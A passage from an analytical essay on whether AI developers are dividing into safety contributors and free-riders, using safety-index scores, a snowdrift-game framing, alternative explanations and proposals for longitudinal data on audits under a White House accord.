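The December scores form two groups. Three developers scored between 2.08 and 2.67, and the other five scored between 0.98 and 1.17. The lowest score was Alibaba's, which the experts graded for the first time in December. The July scores were spread more evenly.

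This doesn't look like the beginning of a split, because the two groups moved slightly closer together on average. The average of the top three rose from 2.17 to 2.35 and the average of the other four rose from 0.82 to 1.10, so the distance between them fell from 1.35 to 1.25. The gap in the middle widened because the members of each group became more alike. The change doesn't look like merging either, because both averages rose, as they would if new laws or public pressure affected everyone.

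Two editions six months apart are too few to show a trend, and the indicators changed between them. The scores also predate the 2026 pledges.

The index mostly measures how well a company manages its own risks. A developer that tested its models thoroughly and wrote a detailed safety policy could score well in several categories while keeping all its methods secret and contributing nothing to shared work, whereas one that published an excellent testing tool would score badly if its internal controls were weak. The index's category for sharing information comes closest to measuring the kind of contribution in the snowdrift model, but it also rewards openness that helps customers and regulators more than rivals.

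### Why one year's record cannot settle the question

The evidence fits a gradient better than a clean split between full contributors and free-riders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the top of both the membership table and the ratings. The order of the other companies depends on the measure, and nearly every company contributes something. Several processes other than the snowdrift game could produce this pattern.

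Google can afford far more safety work than Mistral AI or Cohere. How developers rank as contributors also depends on whether one measures the amount of work they contribute or the share of their capacity. If a large developer lends 20 of its 400 safety staff to joint projects and a small one lends 2 of its 10, the large developer contributes ten times as much work, but the small one gives up four times as large a share of its capacity.

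Companies also face different laws and receive different invitations. The White House accord was an agreement with US companies, so the absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba is not evidence about their willingness to contribute. Both were among 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and Zhipu AI signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit that year. Since 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. When a law requires such work, doing it is weak evidence of what a company would do by choice.

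Gaps also arise when a practice is new. If all 12 developers came to admit embedded evaluators, at a rate of one developer every two months, six would have evaluators after a year and six would not. This even split would be temporary, because all 12 would have evaluators a year later.

Finally, a company can sign an agreement without contributing, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme showed. The six signers of the White House accord have now made the same commitments on paper, but one might give its auditor access to everything for a year while another orders a short review of its documents.

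### What data over time would show

To tell whether developers are splitting into full contributors and free-riders or moving toward one moderate level, researchers would need to measure the same developers' contributions repeatedly, in units that can be added across companies. Suitable units include completed tests that others can use, hours of staff time on joint projects, and days of outside access to unreleased models. Researchers would also need to know each developer's total capacity, so that they don't mistake a company's growth for greater willingness to contribute.

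The processes would leave different traces in such data.

| Process | High contributors | Low contributors | Developers in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Do more | Do less | Move towards one end or the other |
| Merging | Do less | Do more | Stay there |
| New law or public pressure | Same or more | Do more | Do more |
| Gradual adoption of a new practice | Stay there | Catch up one by one | Catch up |
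| Unequal resources | Follow their own growth | Follow their own growth | Follow their own growth |

A narrower spread of contributions would not be enough to show that developers are settling at one moderate level, because a new law or wider adoption of a practice would also narrow it. The spread could even narrow while a gap opened in the middle, as happened to the ratings in 2025. Developers that start in the middle are the most informative, because a split would push them away from the middle and settling at one moderate level would not.

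It would take several years to tell whether the gap between high and low contributors is shrinking. Suppose that six high contributors average 0.8 and six low contributors average 0.2, and that each developer's measurement is typically off by 0.1. An estimate of how much the gap has changed between two years would then typically be off by about 0.08. If the true gap were shrinking by 10 per cent a year, the change would take three years to reach twice that error. Safety work and the companies that do it may change greatly in that time.

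It would be quicker to look at how developers respond to each other. After a large developer publishes a major set of tests or closes a safety team, researchers could check whether its rivals change their safety budgets over the following year to offset the change, as in a snowdrift game, or move in the same direction, as conditional cooperators do.

The accord's deadlines offer a first chance to compare companies that have made the same promise. By February 2027, each of the six should have hired an auditor and set minimum standards for its controls. It would be useful to know how many hours the auditors work, which systems they can examine and what share of their findings the companies publish. If the companies released this information every year, researchers would have consistent annual data on at least half of the large developers.
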